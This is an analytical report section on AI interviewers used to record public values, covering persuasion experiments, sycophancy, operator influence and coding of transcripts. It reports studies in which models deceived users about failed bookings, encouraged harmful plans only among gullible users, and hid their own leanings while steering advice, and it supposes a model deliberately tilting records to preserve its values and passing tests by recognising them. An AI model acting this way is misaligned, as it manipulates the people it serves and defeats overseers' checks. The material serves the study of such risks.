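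Participants also rated how much punishment each act deserved, and the chatbot had only small and inconsistent effects on those ratings. So people may have changed how they used the word "immoral" more than what they cared about.

The shift in the Hong Kong experiment lasted two weeks, while the one Rahman and colleagues measured disappeared within minutes. The studies differed in that the Hong Kong chatbot was meant to persuade, and participants there rated the same acts again, whereas the Americans turned to a new dilemma. A changed opinion on something people have talked through may well last longer than a general shift in priorities. A values card describes the situation discussed in the interview, so the Hong Kong experiment is the closer parallel on this point.

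### The case for helping people reflect

Some designers would reply that an interview about values should change people's answers. Klingefjord and colleagues built Moral Graph Elicitation to get past slogans, and they count it a success that participants said they left with a better idea of what mattered to them. If a chatbot is going to advise millions of people, its developer has good reason to prefer people's considered views to their first answers.

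Research on constructed preferences partly supports this argument. If people construct their answers when asked, then a quick answer to a questionnaire is also constructed, and its speed doesn't make it more authentic. Most people would also trust a decision more after talking it over with a wise friend. An interviewer that didn't help people think would record many opinions they would drop the next day.

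Clarity feels the same whether a person has discovered something or been talked into it. In the Swedish experiment on choice blindness, people gave fluent reasons for positions they had rejected minutes earlier. People who wrote with a biased assistant mostly found it balanced. A participant's report that the conversation helped her think is good evidence that she liked it, but it can't show whether she reached the conclusion herself.

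An AI interviewer's influence also differs from a friend's, because people have many different friends, whose influences on public opinion partly cancel out, and because a friend's advice doesn't go straight into a record of what the public values. When one model interviews everybody and the results help to train the next model, even a small influence becomes part of the evidence for what people want. The person being interviewed may be perfectly happy with the outcome, but what the developer learns will partly reflect its own interviewer.

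### Telling clarification from steering

Three criteria would help to distinguish an interview that clarifies what people value from one that steers them. The person should later endorse any change in their values, the change should not depend on which model asked the questions, and changes across many people should not tend in the same direction.

| Criterion | What experiments have tested |
|---|---|
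| The person endorses the change later | Teng and colleagues asked for new ratings after two weeks, but not whether people endorsed the change |
| The change doesn't depend on the model | Rahman and colleagues found no clear difference between three models, but could have missed a moderate one |
| The changes have no common direction | Rahman and colleagues found a common direction, towards personal values |

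None of these tests involved an interviewer whose task was to record people's values, and each criterion can mislead if researchers apply it alone.

People can keep a view without endorsing it. A chatbot covertly influenced the opinions of the participants in Hong Kong, and they still held their new opinions two weeks later. A better test would be to show the person a statement she wrote before the interview and the one she approved at the end, explain how the interviewer worked, and ask which she stands by. The earlier statement has to be in writing because people's memories of what they used to think can shift along with their opinions. The two statements should also be similar in length and style, since she might otherwise defend the newer one because it is better written.

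Testing whether the model matters requires random assignment and a much larger sample. The sample needed grows with the square of the precision, so to detect a difference of 0.1 points in place of 0.37, Rahman and colleagues would have needed about

50 × (0.37 / 0.1)² ≈ 685

people per model. That is a lot for a university experiment but less than 1% of the number Anthropic interviewed. In case the models share a bias, some participants should also answer the same questions alone in writing or talk to a human interviewer.

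A shift in a common direction is a warning sign, but it can have an innocent cause. If an interview prompts people to think about old age for the first time in years, many of them may come to care more about independence, and a thoughtful human interviewer would have found the same. The people who reflect alone also help identify the cause. If their values shift as much as those of the people who talked to the model, the questions or the extra thinking caused the change. If only the people who talked to the model shift, the model probably caused it.

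The model can also change people's answers without changing the average. Suppose that 100 people rate a value at 3 and another 100 rate it at 7, and that the model moves everyone one point towards the middle. All 200 people have changed their answer, but the average is still 5. A sycophantic model could instead push both groups further from the middle, again without changing the average. Analysts therefore need to examine people with different initial ratings separately, which is possible only if the organisation asked for ratings before the interview.

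A question asked before the interview may influence it, as the fixed questions did in the experiment by Austin and colleagues. An organisation could limit this by asking it of only a random half of participants, and could keep those people's answers from both before and after the interview. Suppose a woman put honesty first before the interview and her mother's peace of mind first afterwards. A developer who sees only the second answer may take it for a firm conviction, but the two answers together suggest that she was still making up her mind.

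## What could make a model steer: training, instructions and feedback

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues did not show why three models all moved people's values in the same direction. A model might steer because it leans towards certain values, because training rewarded it for pleasing people, because its operator's instructions or interests affect the interview, or because it is trying to protect its own values. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others, and little of it comes from interviews.

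### Leanings towards some values

In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for value leanings in language models using 5,728 dilemmas posted in four Reddit advice forums. They used GPT-4o to identify the main value behind each of the two options in a dilemma, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town. They grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four broad values: growth, security, achievement and connection, which includes caring for others. They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash pick one option in every dilemma.

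Each value's score was the average share of dilemmas in which a model chose it over each of the other three. If a model chose growth over connection 60% of the time, over security 57% and over achievement 51%, growth would score 56%. Connection had the lowest score in all three models. Growth beat connection and security, but the difference between growth and achievement could have been due to chance. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same.

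The study compared the models' choices with an even split, not with the choices people would make. Somebody who posts about a friendship has often been let down by the friend, so a sensible human adviser might also tell many of these people to put themselves first. The study shows a consistent pattern in the models' choices, but not that they give connection less weight than people do.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on the same ten value scales, using 150,000 queries per model. Most models were further from the most similar country than any two countries were from each other. The large proprietary models mostly came closest to a type of person, about a tenth of the survey's respondents, who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. That roughly agrees with the preference for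 growth in the Reddit dilemmas. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less in their answers than any national group. This comparison is a little unfair, because one person who answered the same questions thousands of times would also vary less than a nation.

A leaning matters for an interview only if it affects how the model treats the person. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 contested questions, including moral dilemmas and public policy. They first made each model choose a side. In new conversations, they asked it to help a user think the same question through, once for a user who leaned towards the model's side and once for a user who leaned against it. Two other models scored each reply from −4 (strongly against the tested model's side) to +4 (strongly for it). If the two replies score *a* and *b*, then

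model's influence = (*a* + *b*)/2 and user's influence = (*a* − *b*)/2.

For example, scores of +3 and +1 give an influence of 2 for the model's own side and 1 for the user's. For a model that only follows its users, these influences would be 0 and 4.

When users disagreed with the model's side, 46% of replies criticised their position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when users agreed with it. In 85% of the replies that criticised a user's position, the model didn't disclose that it had its own view. The models also pushed their own side more than four times harder on moral questions than on public policy, which is a concern for research on values. But when Pradhan and colleagues asked the same models to argue for a given side, all six did so with almost no trace of the side they had chosen. A leaning that affects advice may therefore not affect another task, and the study didn't test interviewing.

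Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to an interview, reported in *The AI's Poker Face*. They asked 616 people in the UK, before and after a task, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. For the task, some people talked aloud to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their views. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a model with no assigned stance moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on a scale from 0 to 10.

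However, the model wasn't acting as a neutral interviewer. In 73% of these conversations it introduced facts or examples that the participant hadn't mentioned, which a strict set of probes would have prevented. The direction of the shift may reflect a leaning in GPT-4o, a shortage of widely accepted arguments for the other side, or participants' wish to give the more respectable answer after a conversation about equality. The experiment covered only one topic and one model, so it can't separate these explanations.

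### Rewards for pleasing people

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the score depends on people's reactions, the model can raise it by giving people what they want or by changing what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out when changing what people want raises the score.

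The usual mathematics assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward for each action depend on the person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob would rate the first such item at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further item at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total over *H* items is

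−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

From the third item onwards, the system scores higher if it converts Bob than if it leaves him alone. This requires no intent to deceive him, because his later ratings really are high.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences may not prevent unwanted influence. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded them, the system would have a reason to keep him one, even if he began to change his mind. Collecting his preferences again might not help, since he might repeat the ones the system had kept in place. Limiting the system to short-term rewards doesn't remove the problem either, because clickbait brings an immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could either reward unwanted influence or make the system so cautious that it often did nothing.

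One of the eight approaches is to judge the whole interaction by the preferences a person has at the end. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human feedback resembles this. Training an interviewer on participants' ratings of how well its summaries represent them would resemble it too. The interviewer would earn the same reward for accurately describing a participant's values as for talking the participant into values that were easier to describe. This argument is about incentives, and it doesn't show that any real interviewer has learned to exploit them.

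Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can make a model manipulate and deceive users. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, it learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they liked the support.

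The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting easy to win over in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Filtering the training data with another model, or adding safety training, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests.

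The users were artificial, and their descriptions contained fairly plain hints that they were gullible or dependent. Real vulnerability is harder to recognise. Still, the result suggests that spot checks of transcripts could miss an interviewer that mistreats only a few participants. If an interviewer mistreated 2% of participants, a reviewer who read 100 random transcripts would see two such cases on average and have a 13% chance of seeing none.

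OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder case in a real product, an update to GPT-4o that included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who tried it had liked it.

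Companies also train directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of social chat models that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025, aiming to get people to use them more. One version raised the depth of engagement by 18.2%. A later one scored much higher than usual on the model that predicted users' preferences, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Training a commercial interviewer on completion rates or length of answers would similarly reward it for keeping people talking, even if that made the record less accurate.

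Sycophancy also has other sources, and rewards of this kind may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before the models were trained on preferences between answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. That training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in three large sets of human ratings, people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, and often when agreement was appropriate.

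These results don't contradict OpenAI's account, since training a small open model on a fixed set of preferences differs from rewarding a popular chatbot for its users' reactions. But they do mean that leaving out the thumbs-up data isn't enough to make an interviewer neutral. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that even models trained only to continue text gave weight to a claim that came before a question. Dropping an answer because the user objected mostly appeared in later training. Giving way to objections is often harmless in an interview about values, because a model should do so when a participant says its summary is wrong. Giving weight to earlier claims could lead the model to treat a passing remark as a settled view.

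Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The study didn't test interviews, but an interviewer that receives a participant's profile or remembers earlier conversations may also be more agreeable than one that has no such information.

Agreeing with people also doesn't necessarily change their minds. Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and opinion change, though only about one in eleven of their conversations was free of sycophancy, so they had few cases for comparison. People rated the sycophantic conversations as more persuasive and closer to their own views. This suggests that sycophancy may do more to raise an interviewer's satisfaction ratings than to change people's opinions.

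### The operator's instructions and interests

An operator can make a model steer with very little effort. In two other groups, Frantzi and colleagues told the model to hold a position on feminism if it was tenable, but didn't tell it to persuade anyone. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model held that view, and 0.38 points the other way when it held the opposite view. Participants rated the conversations as about equally persuasive whatever the model's position, so no one could have told from their ratings which instruction had more effect.

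The instruction also had side effects. When the model argued that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of 92% of the people who agreed with it but only 24% of those who disagreed. In an interview, a similar pattern would give only some people a chance to explain themselves. An operator who wrote a seemingly minor instruction might not notice this.

The interests of whoever commissions a study can affect it through the choice of questions and categories, even if nobody gives an instruction to take a side. A government may hope to find support for a policy it has already chosen, and a polling firm's client may want good news about a product. The 80,508 interviews are a particularly clear case, because Anthropic had its own model question its own users about AI, classify their answers and pick quotations for staff to review.

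One of Anthropic's published findings illustrates the risk, because an AI company would naturally welcome it. Anthropic reports that people mostly spoke about the benefits of AI from experience, while the harms were more hypothetical. Of those who mentioned benefits for learning, 91% had experienced them in some way, whereas 46% of those who worried that AI would weaken people's ability to think had seen it happen.

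But the interview asked about benefits and harms differently. The benefits question was "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?", which is about people's actual experience. In the two transcripts that participants published, Claude instead asked how AI might develop in ways contrary to their vision. This difference in wording could explain some of the contrast between real benefits and hypothetical harms. The benefits question is also easy to say yes to, since a single step at any time is enough, and 81% of people did. An equally easy question about harm would have been whether AI had ever taken a step away from the person's vision.

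The wording can't explain everything, since participants did report bad experiences when they had them. Among people who said that AI's unreliability led to bad decisions, 79% had seen this first-hand. Anthropic also published plenty of unflattering material. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 27%, and one quoted user blamed conversations with Claude for the loss of a friend. None of this suggests that the company sought a favourable result. A researcher with no stake in AI might have written the same questions, but readers would have less reason to doubt them. Having separate organisations do the interviewing and the coding would also reduce that doubt.

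### Steering on purpose

A model could also steer deliberately. If it has learned to preserve its present values and knows that the interviews will help train its successor, it would have a reason to make the public's recorded values look like its own. It could do this by probing some answers more than others, without asking any question that looked leading.

A tilted record alone wouldn't show that a model was steering deliberately, because a habit could tilt it in the same direction. A better test would be to tell the model in a random half of the interviews that the record will train its successor, and in the other half that nobody will use the record for training. A habit should produce the same tilt in both halves. The case for deliberate steering would be much stronger if the tilt appeared only when the record mattered for training, and if several models with different values each tilted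 it towards their own. A capable model might recognise the test and behave well throughout, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding one.

Researchers can also look inside a model. Pradhan and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that detects a pattern in a model's internal activity. Although Ministral, an open model, followed users' leanings on public policy almost perfectly, the probe could still identify the side the model itself had chosen with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%. The researchers then altered the internal activity of another open model, Qwen, to push against its own side. Its replies went from an average of +1.29 in favour of that side to −1.76 against it. Random changes of the same strength had no such effect.

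That is good evidence that a model's hidden position can cause one-sided advice, but it isn't evidence of a plan. To show a plan, researchers would need to find that the model also represents the effect of its answers on later training, and that removing this representation stops the steering. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT.

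A model's written reasoning is easier to obtain but hard to trust. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private space to reason in. Some of the text was consistent with a strategy for manipulating users, but more often it justified whatever the training had rewarded. A model's reasoning may therefore make harmful behaviour look innocent.

The interview experiments by Wuttke, Guven, Ivey and their colleagues weren't designed to detect deliberate steering, since none of them varied what the interviewer knew about how the record would be used. Deliberate steering in interviews remains a conjecture. An organisation that trains models on interviews has more reason to test for it than one that only publishes a report.

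### How a small influence could build up

If developers train a language model on the values it has recorded, an error in one round can affect the next. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the public and the model each have a position on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number means giving more weight to independence relative to family duties. The public starts at 40 and the model at 60.

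In each round, the model interviews everybody. A share *s* of the gap enters the record, and a share *p* persists in people after the interview. With *s* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.05, the record shows 44 when the true figure was 40, and the public ends the round at 41. The developer then trains the next model to match the record exactly, so that model starts at 44. The new gap is 3 points, or *s* − *p* = 0.15 times the old one. Over many rounds, the public moves by

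*p* × [1 + (*s* − *p*) + (*s* − *p*)² + …] = *p*/(1 − *s* + *p*)

of the first gap. This is 0.05/0.85, or about 6%, so the public settles at about 41.2.

If the developer never corrects the model, it stays at 60. Each interview then closes 5% of the remaining gap, and 20 interviews with the same people close

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

| After round | Public's position if each new model matches the record | Public's position if the model never changes |
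|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 41.2 | 42.0 |
| 3 | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| 20 | 41.2 | 52.8 |

In this example, training on a slightly biased record is much better than ignoring it, because it still brings the model closer to the public. The danger is that the model is corrected too slowly. If each new model moved only a tenth of the way towards the record, the public would eventually move by 0.05/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.05), or about 38%, of the initial gap. Something similar could happen if the rest of the training kept restoring the model's original leaning.

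The result also depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured for an AI interview. Experiments on whether conversations change people's values are consistent with an effect that fades within minutes and with one that lasts for weeks. If *p* is 0.001, the public moves by about 0.1% of the gap when each new model matches the record, and by 2% of the gap after 20 interviews with an uncorrected model. The record can still be wrong when the public has hardly moved, because an uncorrected model would misstate the public's position by about 4 points in every round. When each new model matches the record and *p* is near zero, the error shrinks from 4 points to 0.8 and then to 0.16.

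Assuming that everybody takes part exaggerates the effect of interviews. If only one person in a thousand took part, the public's average would move a thousand times less in the first round. People also talk to friends, read the news and use other models, which may pull them in different directions. But many people talk to a chatbot far more often than any organisation interviews them. If the same leaning affects those conversations, the public could move towards the model between interviews, and even a neutral interviewer would then record the result as what people value.

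## From transcripts to a record of public values

Even if the interviewer influenced nobody, an organisation would have thousands of transcripts, far more than its staff could read closely. To turn them into a record, researchers decide what to count, a model sorts the transcripts, and analysts merge similar answers, pick quotations and publish totals. Any of these steps can remove a value, rename it or make it look more common than it is.

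### Choosing the categories

Researchers call this sorting "coding" and the label they attach to a passage a "code". They can write the codes in advance or derive them from the transcripts. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), language models derived codes from interviews with survivors of firearm violence. They produced about 3,000 different codes on average, too many to use, so a second step grouped these into fewer than 100. The shorter list was readable, but a larger share of its codes had no basis in the interviews, misrepresented them or relied on stereotypes.

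In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept people more involved. Researchers set the policy question, and a model extracted quotations, grouped them into themes and ranked the themes. They applied this method to 1,058 chatbot interviews with American adults about AI and the economy, and to millions of Reddit posts. The method recovered many of the themes in authoritative policy reports. This suggests that it can find the obvious themes, but the comparison can't reveal concerns missing from both the model's output and the reports. Ranking themes by quotations can also give extra weight to talkative people.

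Even when a category has a plain name, its size can depend on how it is defined. In Anthropic's 80,508 interviews, 26.7% of participants worried about unreliability according to one classifier and 37% according to another. The first classifier used answers to the question about concerns. The second searched the whole interview for people who said that unreliable AI got in the way of good decisions. Somebody who complained about invented facts when asked what AI had done for them could therefore count in the second figure but not the first. Both figures may be right, but a reader who sees only one won't know how much the definition affects it.

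### How well models assign values

In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) had four open models and six experts code the same 12 two-hour interviews, each about the hopes and anxieties of someone living in China. The experts, who included anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, marked the most prominent values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 58. The researchers grouped these into Schwartz's ten broad values and took a majority vote to find the top three for each interview. The models coded English translations of the transcripts, given either whole or in pieces, using four different prompts.

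The experts often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.389. Researchers usually want at least 0.67.

The study used three measures to compare each coder's top three values with the experts' verdict. When both lists have three values, F1 is the share they have in common. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared values divided by the number of distinct values across both lists, so two such lists with two values in common score 67% on F1 and 50% on Jaccard. Rank-biased overlap also depends on the order of the values and gives the most weight to those at the top.

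| Coder | F1 | Jaccard | Rank-biased overlap | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30B) | 56.6 | 44.0 | 37.1 | 0.548 across prompts |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 52.1 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 0.540 across prompts |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 50.3 | 38.3 | 30.4 | 0.393 across prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (8B) | 24.9 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 0.128 across prompts |
| One expert against the rest | 58.2 | 44.5 | 52.0 | 0.389 across experts |

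Qwen matched about 1.7 of the three values, almost the same as a typical expert. It was much worse at putting them in order, which is a serious weakness for a record of value priorities. Qwen and Llama also varied less across prompts than the experts did among themselves, so if an organisation runs such a model twice and gets the same answer, that doesn't prove the answer is right.

All four models assigned Security far more often than the experts did. The experts may have missed real instances of it, or the models may have labeled any mention of savings or family worries as a wish for safety. A father who saves for his daughter's education could be thinking of her achievements. The study can't show which explanation is correct because the experts agreed so little with one another.

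Some easy remedies probably wouldn't remove this excess. Taking a majority vote among three models raised F1 by 9.5 points over the average single model, but a vote can't correct an error that all three make. Telling the models to "maintain complete objectivity" didn't reliably improve coding either. When Kostina and colleagues added this instruction to a prompt that described the interviewee, average F1 fell from 49.0 to 44.7 with whole transcripts and rose from 45.8 to 46.7 with split ones.

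Twelve interviews is a very small sample, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Current models may do better, but they would still have to interpret values that people often express indirectly. On more factual questions, models may come closer to human coding. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), a model's counts of research interviews were close to those in the original study's codebook: 10 against 9 for documentation, 21 against 22 for ethics review, and 15 in both for consent procedures. The comparison is loose, because the model read 23 interviews and the codebook covered 30, and similar totals don't show that both picked the same interviews. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) found that people did better than models on difficult sentences but worse on easy ones, which people tended to overcomplicate.

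Difficult passages also divide experts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where models disagreed strongly with one another. An organisation could therefore run several models and send the passages they disagree about to human coders. This wouldn't catch errors the models share, such as the overuse of Security, so people would also need to read some of the undisputed passages.

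### Errors that differ between groups

Coding errors are more harmful when they depend on who is speaking. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites work by Ashwin and colleagues, who found that models' errors in coding interviews were related to interviewees' characteristics. Analysts comparing groups of interviewees could have mistaken these errors for differences of opinion.

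The interviews with survivors of firearm violence suggest one way this can happen. The human coders understood African American English, whereas the models focused too much on colloquial expressions. If a participant who speaks this way describes loyalty to his friends, a model may code his slang instead of that loyalty. High average accuracy could hide the problem if most participants speak standard English. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) argues that coding must be stable across demographic groups as well as accurate overall.

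### One main hope, several concerns and a score

Counting only one main hope per person makes Anthropic's results easy to read, because the shares add up to 100%, but it hides people's other hopes. Learning was the main hope for 8.4% of participants, while another classifier found that 33% mentioned AI's benefits for learning. Similarly, 11.1% mainly wanted free time, while half mentioned saving time as a benefit. The figures in each pair don't measure quite the same thing, but they show how much a single label can leave out.

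The ranking also depends on how finely the researchers divided the hopes. "Professional excellence" came first with 18.8%. But in Anthropic's broader grouping of its nine categories, about a third of participants wanted more room for life outside work, through more time, money or mental energy. That is close to the combined share for life management, time freedom and financial independence (34.3%). Professional excellence and entrepreneurship total 27.5%. Depending on the grouping, a headline writer could therefore report either help with work or more room for life outside it as what people most want.

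Counting several concerns per person preserves more of what people said, but it gives a passing complaint the same weight as a constant fear. Unreliability was the most common concern, but for many people it wasn't the main one. Worry about jobs and the economy was less common but the strongest predictor of a person's overall view of AI. Because hopes and concerns were counted differently, it is also meaningless to compare the 18.8% who hoped for professional excellence with the 26.7% who worried about unreliability.

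Claude rated participants' attitudes to AI on a seven-point scale, and 67% scored 5 or more, which Anthropic counted as positive. On a chart of regions, the average rate of "negative sentiment" is 33%. The two figures add up to 100%, so unless hardly anyone scored 4, the midpoint, Anthropic seems to have counted people with mixed feelings as negative.

Anthropic used a different seven-point scale to analyse the same interviews for economic effects, and this one was skewed in the opposite direction. A score of 1 meant that AI had made a person less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant increasingly large gains, so even a severe loss scored only one point below no change, while a gain could score up to five points above it. This probably had little effect on the average of 5.1, because only 3% of participants reported a loss or no change. But 42% gave no clear indication of how AI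 had affected their productivity. Anthropic warns that Claude inferred many such details from context, so some could be wrong, and that the measures depend on what people happened to mention.

Human checks can show how often a classifier is wrong. In an appendix to an earlier study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic reports that people agreed with Claude's labels 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the category. Anthropic also tested a sentiment classifier on film reviews, and the classifier was right 92% of the time. But film reviewers usually make their verdict clear, so a test on interviews with people who both like and fear AI would be more informative.

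### Merging cards and voting on wisdom

In Moral Graph Elicitation, the software had to merge values cards because different people can describe the same value in different words. It began with an empty pool. For each new card, it searched the pool for cards with similar points of attention, ignoring titles, and a language model judged whether any of them expressed the same value. The model was instructed to match two cards only if someone following either one would pay attention to exactly the same things, and the person behind each card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about. If the model found a match, the software merged the new card into the existing one. Otherwise, it added the new card to the pool.

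This procedure favors the cards that arrive first. Suppose three people's cards are about telling the whole truth, telling the truth gently and sparing people's feelings, and the model matches the gentle card with each of the others but doesn't match those two with each other. If the gentle card arrives first, the other two merge into it and the record contains one value. If the card about the whole truth arrives first, the gentle card merges into it and the card about feelings stays separate. The record then contains two values, and the name of the first no longer mentions gentleness. With 500 participants and 85 values at the end, the model must have merged many cards. Klingefjord and colleagues could have checked for this problem by repeating the merging with the cards in a different order.

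Participants then voted on GPT-4's stories, in which a person moved from one value to another in a particular context, such as dealing with a child who lacks motivation. If a majority of voters thought the change had made the person wiser, the software drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 100 arrows.

To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values, especially high-scoring ones. Suppose people judge honesty wiser than obedience, and kindness wiser than honesty. Honesty and kindness have each won one comparison. But with PageRank's usual settings, obedience scores about 18%, honesty 34% and kindness 47%, because kindness also gets credit for honesty's win over obedience. This assumes that people who prefer kindness to honesty would also prefer it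 to obedience, although nobody in the example has said so.

Klingefjord and colleagues think this method can recognise expertise that a simple vote would miss. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As the researchers added votes, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. The result is promising, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

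The stories are a bigger weakness, because the researchers had GPT-4 make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. In one story, a person who relied on discipline feels exhausted until a conversation about astronomy makes them curious. GPT-4 could just as easily have written about someone who drifted from hobby to hobby until discipline helped them finish something, and participants might have called that person wiser too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Randomly assigning half the participants to each of two opposite stories would help measure this.

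The graph also hides some disagreement. An arrow that 51% of voters support looks the same as one that 95% support. The researchers left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of cases, and ignored a small loop in which the votes led back to where they started.

The participant who had called abortion murder ended up with a card titled "Religious Adherence". In the graph, it ranked below "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. One way to train a model on the graph is to use the highest-ranking value for each context. A chatbot trained like this might encourage the pregnant girl to consult her conscience, whereas this participant had wanted it to tell the girl not to have an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues would reply that the process had found a wiser value behind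 the participant's slogan. To their credit, they kept a record that lets anyone trace a winning value back to what participants said and judge whether it did.

### Quotations and headlines

Readers tend to remember people better than percentages, so the choice of quotations matters. Claude picked out representative quotations for Anthropic's report, and staff checked the ones to be published for identifying details. AI had helped 6% of participants mainly through emotional support and 32% mainly through productivity. But the report quotes a Ukrainian soldier who said that his "AI friends" had pulled him back to life, and many readers will remember him longer than an engineer who finished a task early. It helps that Anthropic prints the percentages beside the stories.

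Anthropic also removed the names of other companies' AI products from people's answers, but kept Claude's. As a result, praise or criticism of a competitor's product reads as a comment on AI in general, while comments about Claude still name it. For example, the report includes a participant who said that Claude had reinforced a false view of their family.

A record of public values may leave out rare ones. To help protect privacy, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude drops any group of conversations below a minimum size. If researchers applied such a rule to interviews about values, a small religious community might not appear in the results.

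The last risk is that a writer attributes the participants' views to everyone. Anthropic originally wrote that "67% of people view AI positively" around the world. On 19 March 2026, the day after publication, it changed this to 67% of interviewees who "expressed net positive sentiment toward AI". The corrected wording limits the figure to what participants, all of them Claude users, expressed in an interview. The Next Web went further than Anthropic's original sentence with a headline about "what humans actually want".

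### Correcting a total for coding errors

If researchers know how often a classifier makes mistakes, they can estimate the true share behind a published one. They need two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with a concern whom the classifier correctly marks as having it. Specificity is the share of people without the concern whom it correctly leaves unmarked. The observed share contains the concerned people it found and the unconcerned people it marked by mistake:

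observed = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Claude coded 6.7% of Anthropic's participants as concerned about existential risk, which includes AI becoming uncontrollable or causing human extinction. As an illustration, assume a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The true share is then

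(0.067 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.037 / 0.77 ≈ 4.8%.

In this example, Claude marked about 5,400 people as having the concern, but some 2,300 of them did not have it. It also missed nearly 800 people who did. Claude wrongly marked only 3% of unconcerned people, but there are so many of them that they make up over two fifths of those it marked.

For a rare concern, the estimated true share depends heavily on specificity. It would be 7.2% if specificity were 0.99, but only 2.3% if it were 0.95. The same classifier can overstate rare concerns and understate common ones. With the original assumptions, the 26.7% classified as worried about unreliability would correspond to a true share of 30.8%. The errors cancel out only when the true share is about 13%.

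A single correction isn't enough if the classifier makes different mistakes with different groups. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have a concern, and the classifier finds 80% of them in both. If it also wrongly marks 3% of people without the concern in the first group and 7% in the second, perhaps because it misreads their dialect, the observed shares are 10.7% and 14.3%. Researchers would need to estimate the errors separately for each group, using hand-coded transcripts. The coders must agree on what counts as a concern, which can be difficult for values, as the experts in the study by Kostina and colleagues show.

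### Whether an interview predicts decisions

An accurate record of people's values may not show what they would choose. Klingefjord and colleagues want values cards to guide a chatbot in situations that nobody discussed in the interviews. They found that participants were about as likely to pick cards written for another scenario (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). This may mean that the cards apply widely, or that people find most of them agreeable in any scenario.

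In a more demanding test, Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had an AI interview 46 adults for about an hour, with ten main questions on subjects from psychology and three to five follow-ups. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict each person's choices.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
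|---|---|
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
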